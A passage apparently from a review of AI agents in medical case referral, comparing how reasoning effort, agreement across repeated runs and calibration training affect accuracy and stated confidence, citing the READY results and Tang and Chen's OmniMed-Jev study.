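More reasoning barely changed the agents' accuracy. Chatrath and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 148 cases at three levels of effort. It produced 72 percent more text at the highest level than at the lowest but got only one more case right, which raised its accuracy from 71.6 to 72.3 percent.

Running an agent several times may give a better referral signal than its stated confidence. In three separate runs on the same 148 cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro returned the same verdict each time on 76.4 percent of them, and about 80 percent of those verdicts were right. In the first half of the READY cases, it was right on only 74.5 percent of the half where its stated confidence was highest, although this was a smaller share of the cases. The two sets of cases differ, but the 148 should have been harder because they contained more indeterminate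 cases. Nobody has tested agreement between runs as a referral rule here. Three runs also cost three times as much as one, and they do not expose errors that the agent repeats. When GPT-5.6 Luna's runs agreed, the verdict was still wrong 30 percent of the time.

Training can make a model's stated probabilities more accurate. In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) trained two versions of a small medical model that interprets images. One wrote its answer as text, and the other directly assigned a probability to each possible answer. When naming the organ or tissue in an image, the text version's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 8 points for the other version. For findings on chest X-rays, the gap was 30 points for the text version and 1 point for the other.

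The benefit is less clear, though, for the ranking of cases, which a threshold depends on. Tang and Chen measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On organs and tissues, the version with direct probabilities scored slightly lower than the text version (0.086 against 0.094). On chest X-rays, the measure fell from 0.078 to 0.010, but this comparison is hard to interpret because the measure is necessarily low for a model that is nearly always right. However, the average error rate along the risk–coverage curve for chest X-rays improved from 25 to 1 percent.

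The comparison is also limited because Tang and Chen had to reconstruct the text version's probabilities, and the direct version received more training signals from the same images. Neither version was an agent searching a patient's record, so the study does not show that similar training would reduce the review those agents need. The READY results are also a reason not to rely on calibration alone. Qwen 3.7 Plus ranked its errors best but had an overall gap of 19 points between stated confidence and accuracy, while GPT-5.5 had a gap of 9 points and ranked its errors less well.
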